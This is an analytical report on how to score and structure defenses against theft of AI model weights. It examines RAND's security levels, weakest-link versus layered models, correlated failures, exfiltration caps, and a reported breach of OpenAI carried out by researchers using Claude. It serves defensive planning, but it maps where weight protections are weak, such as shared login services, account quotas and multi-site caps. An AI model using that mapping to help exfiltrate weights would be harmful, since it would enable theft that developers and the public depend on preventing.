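The results improve in a second version of the game, where a fully protected player is safe however well the others are protected. Full protection by everyone is then the only equilibrium in which players don't randomize, as long as protection costs no more than self-insurance. This version may fairly describe amateurs and ordinary criminals, but it is less convincing for the most capable states (OC5), which some of RAND's experts thought unstoppable. Such a state could also have the resources to attack several developers, or might want one particular model, and being better protected than a rival would then help little.

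### Waiting to see which control fails

A developer can't always tell which of its controls is weakest. Böhme and Moore (2010) studied when it makes sense to wait for attacks to reveal the weakest one. In their "iterated weakest link" model, the defender can pay to block any of 25 possible attacks but can only estimate how much each would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, carries out the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack.

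Similarly, when British banks replaced signatures with a chip and PIN for card payments, fraud in shops fell. Criminals switched to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without the physical card, so many banks gave customers PIN readers for online payments.

Böhme and Moore give an example in which the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. A defender that knows the exact costs blocks the 11 cheapest attacks, because the twelfth would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the $25,000 it would take from the defender.

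With moderate uncertainty, a defender that can invest only once blocks 12 attacks. A defender that can add defenses later blocks only nine at first and suffers an attack in about 6 percent of rounds. But it earns a better return on security spending, 53 percent compared with 31 percent, because it wastes less money defending against attacks that would never have come. With much more uncertainty, the defender that can invest only once blocks no attacks, while the one that can add defenses later still blocks seven at the start.

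The case for waiting weakens as the loss from each attack grows. In the example, an attack takes 2.5 percent of the asset's value, whereas a thief who copies the weights has all of them. Suppose a developer suspects ten weak points, knows that exactly one is real, and can fix each for $1 million. Fixing them all costs $10 million. If the developer waits and is attacked, it bears the cost of one theft plus $1 million for the right repair. If an attack is certain, waiting is therefore cheaper only when a theft costs less than $9 million. If a theft costs $500 million, waiting is cheaper only when the chance of an attack is below about 2 percent. These sums leave out harm to anyone other than the developer, and Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their model also ignores such public costs.

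The developer may not learn anything from a theft of weights, either. A bank sees fraudulent payments in its accounts, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. Even if the developer discovers the theft and finds the weak point, the repair protects only its future models.

Delaying some security spending is easier to justify if the developer can learn from attacks that don't succeed. Red-team tests, failed intrusions and incidents at other companies can show where the money is needed. This wouldn't work for a guarded data center, which takes too long to build after a test reveals the need for one. Böhme and Moore found that large up-front costs made patient defenders invest more at the start when uncertainty was moderate.

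### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Reliability engineers distinguish series systems, which fail if any component fails, from parallel systems, which work as long as one component does. Separate routes to the weights form a series system, because a thief needs only one open route. The layers on a single route form a parallel system, because a thief has to defeat all of them. The names are confusing here because a thief may well meet "parallel" layers one after another.

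*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) models an attacker that sees every defense and picks the cheapest plan. The defender has a fixed budget and tries to make that plan as expensive as possible. Suppose three routes cost $1 million, $2 million and $4 million to attack, and every attack succeeds. The defender has $3 million, and each dollar it spends on a route adds a dollar to the cost of attacking it. It should spend $1 million on the cheapest route, so that two routes cost $2 million each, and then split the rest equally between those two. The cheapest attack then costs $3 million. If the defender had spent everything on the most expensive route, the attacker could still get in for $1 million.

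This is how a developer would spend if an assessor scored it by its weakest route. But the result assumes that a dollar buys the same improvement everywhere. Azaiez and Bier note that when it doesn't, the best defense may not start with the weakest component. Suppose a thief has two routes, which cost $1 million and $2 million to try, and each attack succeeds half the time. The thief tries the cheaper route first and moves to the other only after failing, so the expected cost is $1 million plus half of $2 million, or $2 million. For the same money, the defender can add either $1 million to the cost of the cheaper route or $3 million to the cost of the other. The first option raises the thief's expected cost to $3 million, and the second raises it to $3.5 million.

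The advice is nearly reversed for layers. A thief who has to defeat every layer does best to test the hardest one early, to avoid wasting money on an attempt that will fail anyway. If all layers cost the same to attack, the defender should therefore reinforce the strongest first. All of these results concern defenses that raise the attacker's costs. Azaiez and Bier acknowledge that some computer attacks cost almost nothing. For those attacks, it may be more realistic to treat defenses as lowering the chance of success.

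*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) models a defender and an attacker who each choose how much effort to put into each component. If the defender puts in effort t and the attacker T, the component holds with probability tᵐ/(tᵐ + Tᵐ). The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. Equal efforts give each side an even chance.

Suppose the attacker and defender have the same costs and value the system equally. With one component and m = 1, each expects to keep a quarter of the system's value after paying for its effort. If there are two separate routes, the defender's expected gain falls to zero, so it would do no worse by giving up. If there are two layers instead, the same is true of the attacker.

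A defender with two routes to protect still does worse than the attacker when the attacker's effort costs twice as much as the defender's. The defender keeps about 15 percent of the system's value, compared with 26 percent for the attacker. But if m rises to 2, the same cost disadvantage makes the attacker give up altogether. A large enough cost advantage can overcome the handicap of having more than one route to protect.

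A defender can also put several layers on every route. Hausken shows that with enough layers on each, the defender can do as well as possible for any finite number of routes. This result assumes that components fail independently.

### From separate agents to one developer's controls

Varian's results about who shirks do not apply to a checklist of security controls, because free riding requires agents with interests of their own. The same management pays for a door lock and a login system, and suffers if either fails. The 106 entries in RAND's SL3 benchmark are not separate agents, so adding another does not increase free riding.

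The people who operate the controls are a closer match. A research team that wants quick access to the weights bears the full inconvenience of a login rule but only part of the company's loss from a theft. Suppliers fit better still, because a company that sells server parts might lose only a customer if its negligence led to the theft of the developer's model. If a flaw in those parts alone can open a route to the weights, the supplier's low stake can limit the security of the whole system. A contract that sets a minimum standard and makes the supplier liable for falling below it would work much like Varian's due-care rule.

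Free riding can also cancel out the benefit of extra layers when different teams run them. In the model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, a system crashes only if every team member fails, and each member becomes more likely to fail as the team grows. Suppose a crash costs each member 100, and keeping one's own failure probability down to f costs ln(1/f). One member working alone chooses a 1 percent chance of failure. Two members each choose 10 percent, and since both must fail, the chance of a crash is still 1 percent and the added layer brings no extra security. Other cost functions give less extreme results, but a developer should not assume that a second team will work as hard as the first did alone.

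The models with a single defender apply more directly to a developer's controls, but to use them the developer has to know which controls guard separate routes and which are layers on the same route. A list of met and unmet controls doesn't contain that information.

An assessor's scoring rule can also differ from how a defense works. If an assessor scores controls that back each other up by the weakest one, the developer will spend money bringing all of them up to standard. Grossklags and colleagues warn that demanding full protection from everyone wastes resources when security depends on the best single effort, and that staff may come to ignore such a policy. They cite a survey in which 35 percent of white-collar employees admitted to breaking security rules.

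### Spending $4 million under each rule

A hypothetical developer meets 44 of the 50 controls on a list and has $4 million to spend. It does not require hardware login keys on an old internal system, a control this example places at SL2. Adding them would cost the full $4 million because the system needs rebuilding. The developer also lacks five SL3 controls that cost $800,000 each. It can afford either the login keys or the five SL3 controls.

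| Result | Buys the five cheaper controls | Buys the login keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 98% | 90% |
| Floor level | SL1 | SL2 |
| Cheapest theft, if each gap is a separate route | $8,000 | $300,000 |
| Added cost of a theft, if the controls are layers on one route | $750,000 | $250,000 |

A developer buys the cheaper controls if it is scored by the average, and the keys if it is scored by its floor level. If each gap is a separate route to the weights, the keys are a much better purchase. Without them, a thief with a stolen password can take the weights for $8,000, which is within RAND's $10,000 budget for an OC2 operation, and the other five controls do nothing to prevent it. With the keys, the cheapest remaining route costs $300,000, which is closer to a crime syndicate's budget.

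If the controls are layers on one route, the thief must defeat every layer present. In the example, each cheaper control adds $150,000 to the cost of the theft, and the keys add $250,000. The five cheaper controls together add $750,000, three times as much as the keys, so scoring by the average leads to the better purchase.

The rules lead to the same choice when the worst gap is also the cheapest to fix. If the keys cost $500,000, a developer scored by the average would buy them first and still have enough for four of the other controls. The rules conflict when a serious weakness is expensive to repair, and old systems are a common source of such weaknesses. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) describes how organizations depend on weakly protected "boat anchors" of limited value, through which a skilled attacker can enter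 the network.

The floor level can also leave a developer with no reason to improve. If the keys cost $6 million and the developer can't afford them this year, nothing else it buys will raise its floor. It might save the money for the keys, but it might just as easily spend it on something other than security.

A developer can game both rules. Under the average, it could cancel a $2 million guard contract and buy two of the $800,000 controls instead. This would save $400,000 and raise its score by one control, even if the guards had been the only thing preventing a break-in. Weighting the controls makes this trade less attractive, but the developer can still choose the controls that offer the most points per dollar.

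A developer scored by its floor level gains more from disputing the list of required controls. Getting one difficult control removed or defined more loosely could raise its score by a whole level. It could also declare the old system out of scope, although a thief could still attack it.

Strict scoring also gives the developer a reason not to look for its own weaknesses. Admitting to a new gap lowers its rating only slightly under the average but can lower it by several levels under the floor rule. A security chief whose contract depends on the company's level might hesitate to hire a good red team. An assessor could reduce the temptation by letting a developer keep its level for a fixed period while it repairs a gap that it reported itself, but the developer might then hold a high rating while its weights can still be stolen.

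## Why one unmet control can be enough

Strict scoring can discourage developers from looking for their own gaps, so it needs a good justification. The usual one is that a thief doesn't have to beat a developer's average defense. The argument has four premises:

1. Several separate routes lead to the weights. A thief might break in over the network, bribe an employee or walk out of the data center with a disk.
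2. One open route is enough to take the whole file.
3. The thief can find the easiest route, or can keep trying routes until one works.
4. Strength on one route does nothing to protect another.

If all four premises hold, the weights are about as safe as the easiest route to them. Weakest-link scoring also depends on a fifth premise, that an unmet control leaves a route open. This is the most doubtful of the five, and the comparison with a chain makes it easy to overlook.

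### The extra copy

RAND illustrates the argument with a system that has comprehensive security, except that a less secure second copy of the weights exists. A thief can take that copy, for example from a researcher's machine, without getting past the guards, login keys and output limits on the main server.

Extra copies are easy to create. RAND mentions backups, research teams' working copies, files left over from training, and forgotten temporary copies. It also gives examples from outside AI. Thieves stole a US government employee's laptop that held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and service members. An employee of London's Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street, and it contained details of the airport's security patrols. A weight file is much larger than the data in either case, but a portable drive can hold a terabyte.

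At SL2, the benchmarks require the developer either to prevent unauthorized copies of the weights or to search its network for them regularly. A developer that met every other SL2 control but not this one could still lose its weights. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot simply make another copy.

RAND generalizes from the example, writing that distinct attacks "can often act as independent paths toward reaching the weights". They are not always independent. A stolen password may be the whole attack or only its first step, and the category of running unauthorized code overlaps considerably with the others. A single route may use several of the 38 attacks on RAND's list in turn, so the list should not be read as 38 separate routes.

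### Five routes, one of them weak

Suppose five separate routes lead to the weights. A thief has a 2 percent chance of success on each of four routes and a 30 percent chance on the fifth. If the outcomes are independent and the thief can try every route, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.70 ≈ 0.35

The developer can then improve either the four strong routes or the weak one.

| Change | Average chance per route | Chance of theft |
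|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 35% |
| Halve the risk on the four strong routes | 6.8% | 33% |
| Cut the weak route to 2% | 2.0% | 10% |

The routes have an average success rate of 7.6 percent, but the chance of losing the weights through at least one of them is about one in three. That chance changes little if the routes aren't independent. It is 30 percent if the well-defended routes work only when the poorly defended one does, and 38 percent if no two routes ever work together.

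Reliability engineers reach the same conclusion about systems that fail when any component fails. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Importance and Optimized Reliability Allocation (Analytical)* advises improving the least reliable component first. It defines a component's importance as the rate at which system reliability rises as that component's reliability rises. For three components with reliabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the first has an importance of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and the other two have importances of 0.63 and 0.56.

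By this measure, cutting the weak route's chance of success by one percentage point lowers the overall chance of theft by 0.92 points, while the same cut to a strong route lowers it by 0.66. That difference is modest, so the weak route matters so much mainly because it has 30 points to remove and each strong route has only two. ReliaSoft adds that raising a component's reliability from 70 to 75 percent is usually easier than raising it from 90 to 95. That would be another reason to start with the weak route, though an old system that needs rebuilding could be an exception.

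### Small risks add up

After the developer fixes the weak route, each route has at most a 2 percent chance of success, but the overall chance of theft is still about 10 percent. An assessor who looked only at the weakest route would miss most of that risk.

Scoring a developer only by its weakest route understates the risk more as the number of routes grows. Suppose one developer has a single route with a 10 percent chance of success, and another has 20 routes with a 5 percent chance each. The second developer gets the safer score, but a thief who can try all 20 routes has a 64 percent chance of getting its weights.

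RAND's starting rule for assigning controls has a similar limitation, because it applies to one attack at a time and allows each up to a 20 percent chance of success. If five independent attacks each had a 15 percent chance of reaching the weights, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 56 percent. The real figure should be lower, since RAND counts partial progress toward the weights as success.

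When every risk is small, the chance of theft is close to the sum of the risks. Five routes at 2 percent each give a 9.6 percent chance of theft, and their sum is 10 percent. Adding the risks is then a better approximation than using only the largest one, which favors aggregate scoring. But the assessor would need the probability of theft by each route, and a list of met and unmet controls doesn't provide it.

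### Whether the thief finds the weak route

The average of 7.6 percent is the chance of success for a thief who picks a route at random and gets a single attempt. A thief who knows the weak route has a 30 percent chance on the first attempt. The difference shrinks as they try more routes.

| Number of routes the thief can try | Picks routes at random | Starts with the weak route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 30% |
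| 2 | 15% | 31% |
| 3 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 29% | 34% |
| 5 | 35% | 35% |

So a patient thief doesn't need to know which route is weak. Knowing this matters most when the developer is likely to notice a failed attempt and stop the next one. Good alarms on the four strong routes then give the weak fifth route some protection too, contrary to the fourth premise, unless the thief goes straight to it.

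Attackers vary greatly in how much they know. The attackers RAND classes as amateurs include people who attack large numbers of systems indiscriminately and may never study any one developer. An insider may already know where the weak point is. At SL3, RAND advises developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they have spent more time researching the system than the people who built it. Widely available tools now also let people with very little expertise check systems for many known flaws.

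Another exception to the fourth premise is a control that protects several routes at once. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and the limit covers every network connection. It slows the theft whether the thief used a stolen password, malicious code or a dishonest engineer, so a gap in the developer's login rules is less dangerous with the limit in place. The limit does not protect against a stolen disk or a forgotten copy elsewhere. The fourth premise is most convincing for routes that have little in common, such as a network intrusion and a physical break-in. RAND applies it to whole categories of attack, not to individual controls.

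### Routes and controls

Weakest-link scoring takes the minimum over controls, but the argument from separate routes supports a minimum over routes. Suppose that any one of the controls on a route is enough to block it. If a met control again scores 1 and an unmet one 0, a route is closed when the largest score on it is 1. The weights are safe if that holds for every route, so the right score is

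min over routes (max over the controls on each route)

If there are three routes, each closed by either of two controls, a developer that lacks one of the six controls still has every route closed. If it lacks two, only three of the 15 possible pairs of missing controls leave a route open. In all 15 cases, the average over controls is 67 percent and the minimum is 0, so neither score distinguishes the three dangerous cases from the other 12.

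Real barriers are rarely fully dependable, but a part's position in a system can still matter more than how often it fails. ReliaSoft describes a system in which some faults cause failure on their own and others only in combination. At 100 hours of operation, faults expected once every 700,000 hours or more matter more than faults expected every 100 to 1,000 hours, because the rare ones can bring the system down alone. By 500 hours, the frequent faults matter more.

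Some controls in RAND's benchmarks don't block an attack route. SL3 requires a risk register, which is a record of the system's known security risks. It also requires honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it. RAND notes that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective. A developer that met every control through SL3 except honeypots would still have a floor level of SL2.

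Meeting a control doesn't guarantee that the attack route is blocked, either. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks meant to be disconnected from the internet found unintended communication about 300 times a year. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, the size of 38 one-terabyte models, because an access permission was too broad. RAND also assumes that some attacks are still unknown to security experts, and no list can include controls designed for those.

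If a list covered every route to the weights and the assessor made no mistakes, weakest-link scoring would never pass a developer with an open route, but it would fail many developers that had none. Whether those failures are acceptable depends partly on how many of the listed controls are the only barrier on some route, and RAND's benchmarks do not include that number.

### When a requirement combines "all" and "any"

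One of RAND's SL3 requirements does spell out its own logic. It concerns interfaces, the software through which people and programs use the weights. Every interface to every copy must have at least one approved safeguard. RAND suggests three:

- The interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and found hard to abuse, such as taking in text and returning text.
- Users can run any code they like, but the total output is limited, for instance to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.
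- Users work freely on an isolated network, and guards or other measures keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room.

A developer needs only one safeguard on each interface, but every interface must have one. Suppose two developers each have six interfaces and three safeguards to choose from. Developer C puts one suitable safeguard on each interface. Developer D puts all three on five interfaces and none on the sixth. An assessor who lists every combination of interface and safeguard separately will have 18 entries for each developer.

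| Result | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Entries met | 6 of 18 (33%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Minimum over the 18 entries | 0 | 0 |
| Interfaces with at least one safeguard | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| RAND's requirement | Met | Not met |

The average puts D far ahead, although D has an unprotected interface. The minimum over entries fails both developers, even though the other one did everything RAND asked. Scoring the requirement as a single control correctly fails only D, because the requirement's wording already specifies how the "all" and "any" conditions combine.

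Developer D's mistake would be easy to make. RAND warns that many existing workflows have none of the three safeguards because they give users full access to the weights. Examples include popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. A company could protect its public products well and still overlook a tool its own researchers use every day.

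An assessor still needs judgement to apply the rule. RAND lets the security team reject any of the three safeguards as too weak or approve others, so two developers could meet the same requirement with quite different protection.

### Gaps that matter to only one kind of attacker

A gap can also be useful to only some attackers. The SL3 benchmark is meant to stop both insiders and outside criminal groups, and the controls needed against them overlap only partly. RAND therefore included every control needed against either group.

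SL3 requires a developer to tell employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights. This requirement is meant to deter disloyal staff and seems unlikely to deter a crime syndicate abroad. A developer that lacked only this control would have a floor level of SL2, even if it defended against outsiders as well as a developer at SL3.

Many controls against insiders also help against outsiders, though, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account or laptop can do much of what that employee could. Under SL3, at most 100 people can run their own code on the weights through the output-limited interface, and at most 20 can copy the weights. These limits leave fewer employees to bribe and fewer accounts worth stealing.

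An assessor could report two results, such as SL3 against outside groups and SL2 against insiders. This would give readers more information than a single floor level, but someone would first have to decide which attackers each control is meant to stop. The split would also be less useful at SL4 and above, since a state can recruit insiders as well as hack from outside.

### What two break-ins reached

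The breach of LastPass, a password-storage company, began on an employee's personal computer. RAND reports that the computer was running software with a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. The attackers went on to reach sensitive company material. The case supports the idea that attackers can go around a company's main defenses, since the breach started outside the office, in a program unrelated to the company's business.

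The breach is weaker evidence that one unmet control was enough. The outdated software let the attackers into the employee's computer, but they still had to get from there to the company's data. A control at either stage might have stopped them. When a route has several steps, the same breach can be blamed on a gap at any of them, so it is hard to single out one missing control as the cause.

In September 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI disclosed that they had broken into OpenAI. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and combined a flaw in another company's software with a separate problem on OpenAI's side. They took control of employee accounts and showed that they could propose a change in the private repository that holds OpenAI's core source code.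 They stopped without examining the code and updated their report to OpenAI, which paid them $6,500.

In CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, the three-person team said it went from first discovery to repository access in under 72 hours. That is less labor than RAND describes for an OC2 operation, in which one professional works for several weeks. The comparison is rough because the team members were specialists using a capable AI model. Still, the case weakens the argument that a weak point is safe because attackers are unlikely to find it.

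The researchers did not report reaching any model weights. Because they stopped early, the incident does not show whether a criminal could have gone from the repository to the weights. A proposed code change also has to be accepted, so a developer that enforced RAND's two-person rule for sensitive code would still have had a barrier.

Asiae's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident* describes an earlier intrusion, in early 2023, in which a hacker got into an internal OpenAI chat room and took confidential information from employees' discussions of AI technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and trains its GPT models. Some control had clearly failed, but that failure did not give the hacker access to the weights.

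## Defense in depth and why one gap may not be decisive

The chat-room intrusion at OpenAI did not reach the weights. Security engineers aim for this result through defense in depth, which means putting several barriers, or layers, on the same route so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. A missing layer makes the attack easier, but the attack still fails as long as another layer holds. If most controls are such layers, one unmet control is weak evidence that a thief can take the weights.

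A thief attacking over the network might first need an employee's login, then a way to run unapproved code on the server that holds the weights, then the key that decrypts them, and finally a connection fast enough to carry the file out. A developer without hardware login keys makes the first step much easier, but the thief still has to complete the other three.

### RAND's independent layers

RAND lists independent security layers as a separate requirement, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers count as independent if each is "believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". An alarm that an intruder can switch off with a stolen administrator password is therefore not independent of the login system.

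The numbers rise mainly because of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. RAND expects SL3 attackers to have one occasionally, SL4 attackers to have many, and SL5 attackers to produce new ones at a high pace. If the layers have nothing in common, an attacker needs a separate flaw for each, and every use of a flaw risks exposing it. RAND gives no calculation for choosing two, four and eight.

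Under its rule for testing layers, reviewers test each layer separately, and the system's security has failed if any layer fails, even though the point of having several layers is that one can fail. The rule forces developers to repair a broken layer while the weights are still safe. Otherwise, a developer with two layers, one of them broken, may not notice that only one is left, because nobody has stolen anything yet. The rule also means that a developer with three sound layers and one broken one misses the SL4 requirement, just as a developer with no sound layers does.

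### How shared causes undo the multiplication

Suppose an attack route has four layers of defense, and each fails against 10 percent of attacks. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Removing a layer raises this tenfold to one in 1,000, which is still much lower than the one in ten that a single layer would give.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that defeats every layer, such as the theft of an administrator account. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It would occur in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of attacks, so the chance that all four layers fail would be about one in 100, which is 100 times as high as before.

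| Number of layers | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 55 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 912 | 1 in 99 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, going from four layers of defense to eight adds almost no protection. A developer with four layers would do better to look for what they have in common than to build more.

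Single sign-on, where employees use one login for all company systems, can make several layers of defense depend on the same login service. RAND recommends it at SL1 because it leaves attackers fewer ways in. This is sensible, but an attacker who compromises the login service also compromises every layer that trusts it. RAND cites a breach at Okta, a login service provider, that affected hundreds of companies.

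Widely used software creates the same problem. OpenSSL, which many servers use to encrypt their connections, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years. Physical layers can depend on a network too. RAND's examples include a hack of the security company Verkada that exposed 150,000 cameras, some of them in Tesla factories and jails. A thief who can watch the guards remotely through their own cameras has weakened the building's physical defenses.

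Sometimes safeguards fail together because one attacker is acting as several people. A rule that two employees must approve each code change fails if the attacker controls both of their computers. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period, such as 24 hours, so that an attacker can't propose and approve a change overnight.

Shared causes also affect how much a missing layer matters. Suppose three of the four layers depend on the same administrator account, as in the example above. The chance that all four fail is about one in 930. Removing one of the three layers that share the account raises it to one in 550, while removing the fourth layer raises it to one in 93, yet a checklist would deduct the same amount in both cases.

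*SL5 Standard for AI Security* tries to avoid shared flaws by requiring at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every link between facilities. That way, a back door in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. The draft quotes official US guidance that such variety can add complexity and lead to mistakes. It also leaves open whether even several devices in series can protect long-distance links against the most capable states.

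### Failing together without a shared part

Removing every shared account and supplier still might not make layers independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the probability that two defenses, A and B, both miss the next attack:

QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

QA and QB are the average chances that defenses A and B miss an attack. θA and θB are their chances of missing one particular attack, and the covariance measures whether θA and θB tend to be high for the same attacks. Multiplying QA by QB gives the chance that both defenses miss an attack only if the covariance is zero.

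For example, suppose half of all attacks are easy to stop and half are hard. Each of two layers stops every easy attack and misses 20 percent of the hard ones, so each misses 10 percent overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 percent. The true rate is half of 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 percent, because the same attacks are hard for both layers to stop, even though the layers share no parts and fail independently against any given attack. A thief who uses only hard attacks gets past both layers 4 percent of the time.

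If each layer easily stopped the attacks that the other struggled to stop, no attack would get past both. Littlewood and Strigini therefore don't regard independent failures as the ideal. Keeping layers apart, for instance with separate teams and power supplies, can at best make their failures nearly independent. Choosing each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others could make them even less likely to fail together.

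They call claims of independence "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, separately written versions of the same program failed together much more often than independence would predict. But systems that combined several versions were much more reliable on average than a single version, so layers are worth having even when their failures are correlated.

RAND considers a layer independent if it still holds when the others fail. Two layers could meet this definition and still be weak against the same kind of attack. A similar definition treats two encryption methods as independent if breaking one doesn't help to break the other. Littlewood and Strigini criticize it for leaving out other causes of joint failure.

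Under this formula, an assessor also can't tell how good a pair of layers is by evaluating each separately, and the two best products on the market may not make the best pair. Averaging the scores of individual controls, or taking the lowest, leaves out the covariance.

### What tests of layered products found

Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, measured this overlap for the testing company NSS Labs. Its engineers tested 37 commercial security products, including firewalls and antivirus programs, with attacks that exploit known software flaws, and recorded which attacks each product missed. The network products faced up to 1,711 attacks and the antivirus products 43. For 606 pairs of products, Frei then compared how often both missed the same attack with the rate predicted by multiplying their individual failure rates.

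Only 19 of the pairs blocked everything. Multiplication underestimated the rate for 91 percent of the pairs. For those pairs, the real rate was on average 6.1 times the estimate, and in the worst case 87 times. Frei attributed the overlap to vendors relying on the same sources of threat information, which leaves them with the same blind spots.

Of the nine firewalls tested in 2013, a single firewall missed 4.0 percent of attacks on average, and a pair missed 0.87 percent, compared with a predicted 0.15 percent. Eight attacks, or 0.47 percent, got past all nine. Adding a second firewall therefore removed more than three quarters of the misses, while adding the other seven removed less than half of the remainder. The eight attacks make up about 12 percent of an average firewall's misses, close to the tenth assumed in the administrator account example.

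*Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, by Boggs, Du and Stolfo, reports a less worrying result. It studied websites that automatically infect a visitor's computer. For five and a half weeks, the researchers had deliberately vulnerable computers follow links from spam emails. They kept the email, web address, network traffic and malicious file from each infection, so they could test products that inspect different things against the same attack. They sorted the attacks into 36 groups and counted a group as detected only if a product caught every attack in it.

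Detections by the more than 40 products overlapped only slightly more than they would have if the products had been independent. The best antivirus program detected 29 of the 36 groups, and the best system for flagging dangerous web addresses detected 22. Three groups got past both, compared with the 2.7 expected if the two were independent, and a spam filter caught all three.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Frei's averages imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 (where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect agreement) between the failures of two firewalls, and about the same for two antivirus products. But the antivirus products each missed 45 percent of attacks, so pairs of them failed together only 1.3 times as often as predicted, while pairs of firewalls did so 5.8 times as often. The products that Boggs and colleagues tested also failed often, initially missing about two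 thirds of the groups on average. A weak correlation barely changes how often poor layers fail together, but it can make the prediction far too low for good layers, which those around model weights are supposed to be.

New attacks may also be a shared weakness. When Boggs and colleagues retested the products over the following weeks, the average number of groups detected rose from 11 to 27. Late detections came an average of 5.7 days after the attack. Such updates help a company clean infected computers, but they don't help a developer whose weights have already been stolen.

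Both studies tested commercial products against known or widespread attacks, and Frei used no zero-days. They provide little evidence of how often defenses such as a guard and an encryption system fail together against a state attacker. Boggs and colleagues note that data on the most sophisticated attackers is nearly impossible to collect.

### Defeating the layers one at a time

So far the thief has had to beat every layer in a single attempt. A patient thief could instead work through them one at a time. If each attempt on a layer succeeds 10 percent of the time, beating four independent layers at once takes 10,000 attempts on average. A thief who can stay inside after beating each layer needs about ten attempts per layer, or 40 in total. The thief may also learn from each layer, such as from internal documents that describe the next one. If the developer uses standard software, the thief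 can buy a copy and practice on it without the developer seeing.

Layers can still work well if the developer catches the thief between attempts. Suppose the developer notices each failed attempt with probability d, and noticing one ends the operation. The thief then gets past one layer with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9d), and past all four with that probability raised to the fourth power.

| Chance of noticing a failed attempt | Chance that the thief gets past four layers |
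|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.11% |
| 100% | 0.01% |

The one in 10,000 figure holds only if the developer notices every failed attempt. Without any detection, the four layers just delay the thief. If a single monitoring system watches all four layers, it is a common cause of failure for the whole route, and a developer without it has a much bigger gap than one missing entry suggests.

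Some of RAND's SL4 controls address this weakness. Hardware prevents anyone from editing the monitoring logs, for instance by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network, so an intruder can't erase the evidence. The developer also treats details of its weight security as sensitive, so a thief can learn less about the defenses.

### Limiting how much data can leave

A cap on outgoing data also slows a thief whom nobody has noticed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires one on every "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network with direct access to the weights. Hardware enforces the cap, which is meant to hold even if the other measures fail. The length of the delay depends on the limit and on how much data the thief needs. The table uses RAND's example limits for a one-terabyte model and assumes, as RAND advises, that a thief may need only a tenth of the file.

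| Limit | Time to take the whole file | Time to take a useful tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One server sending 400 KB an hour (SL3) | 285 years | 29 years |
| One researcher using 1 GB a month (SL3) | 83 years | 8 years |
| 50 researchers using 1 GB a month each (SL3) | 20 months | 2 months |
| Hardware cap of 5% of the file a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| Isolated network releasing 50 GB a month (SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |

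The SL3 quotas are a strong barrier against one dishonest researcher but a weak one against a thief who controls all 50 accounts. The 50 quotas, fully used, would add up to 60 percent of the file a year, compared with RAND's example limit of 1 percent.

The quotas therefore rely on other controls. The developer has to stop a thief from creating new accounts or taking over existing ones, and someone has to notice when many researchers use their full allowance at once. If software enforces the quota, the developer also has to protect that software. RAND's SL4 hardware limit avoids that problem, for instance by using cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. A thief can't bypass such a limit with a stolen password, but someone in the server room could still replace the cable, so the limit relies on the guards.

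The SL5 limit looks weaker than the SL4 limit, at least for a one-terabyte model, though the two would be equal for a 12-terabyte model. The SL5 limit also covers disks and paper, and several people must review and approve anything that leaves. An SL5 developer must also meet the SL4 controls, so the tighter SL4 limit should still apply to its network connections.

Tight caps are hard to combine with a popular product. A yearly cap of five percent of a terabyte allows 50 gigabytes, enough for about 30,000 answers of 750 words a day. That might suit a research team, but it is far too little for a chatbot with millions of users. This may be partly why some of RAND's experts considered such limits so disruptive. A developer could serve more people by running several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. But a thief who had broken into ten of them could take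 a different part of the file from each and finish in about ten weeks instead of two years.

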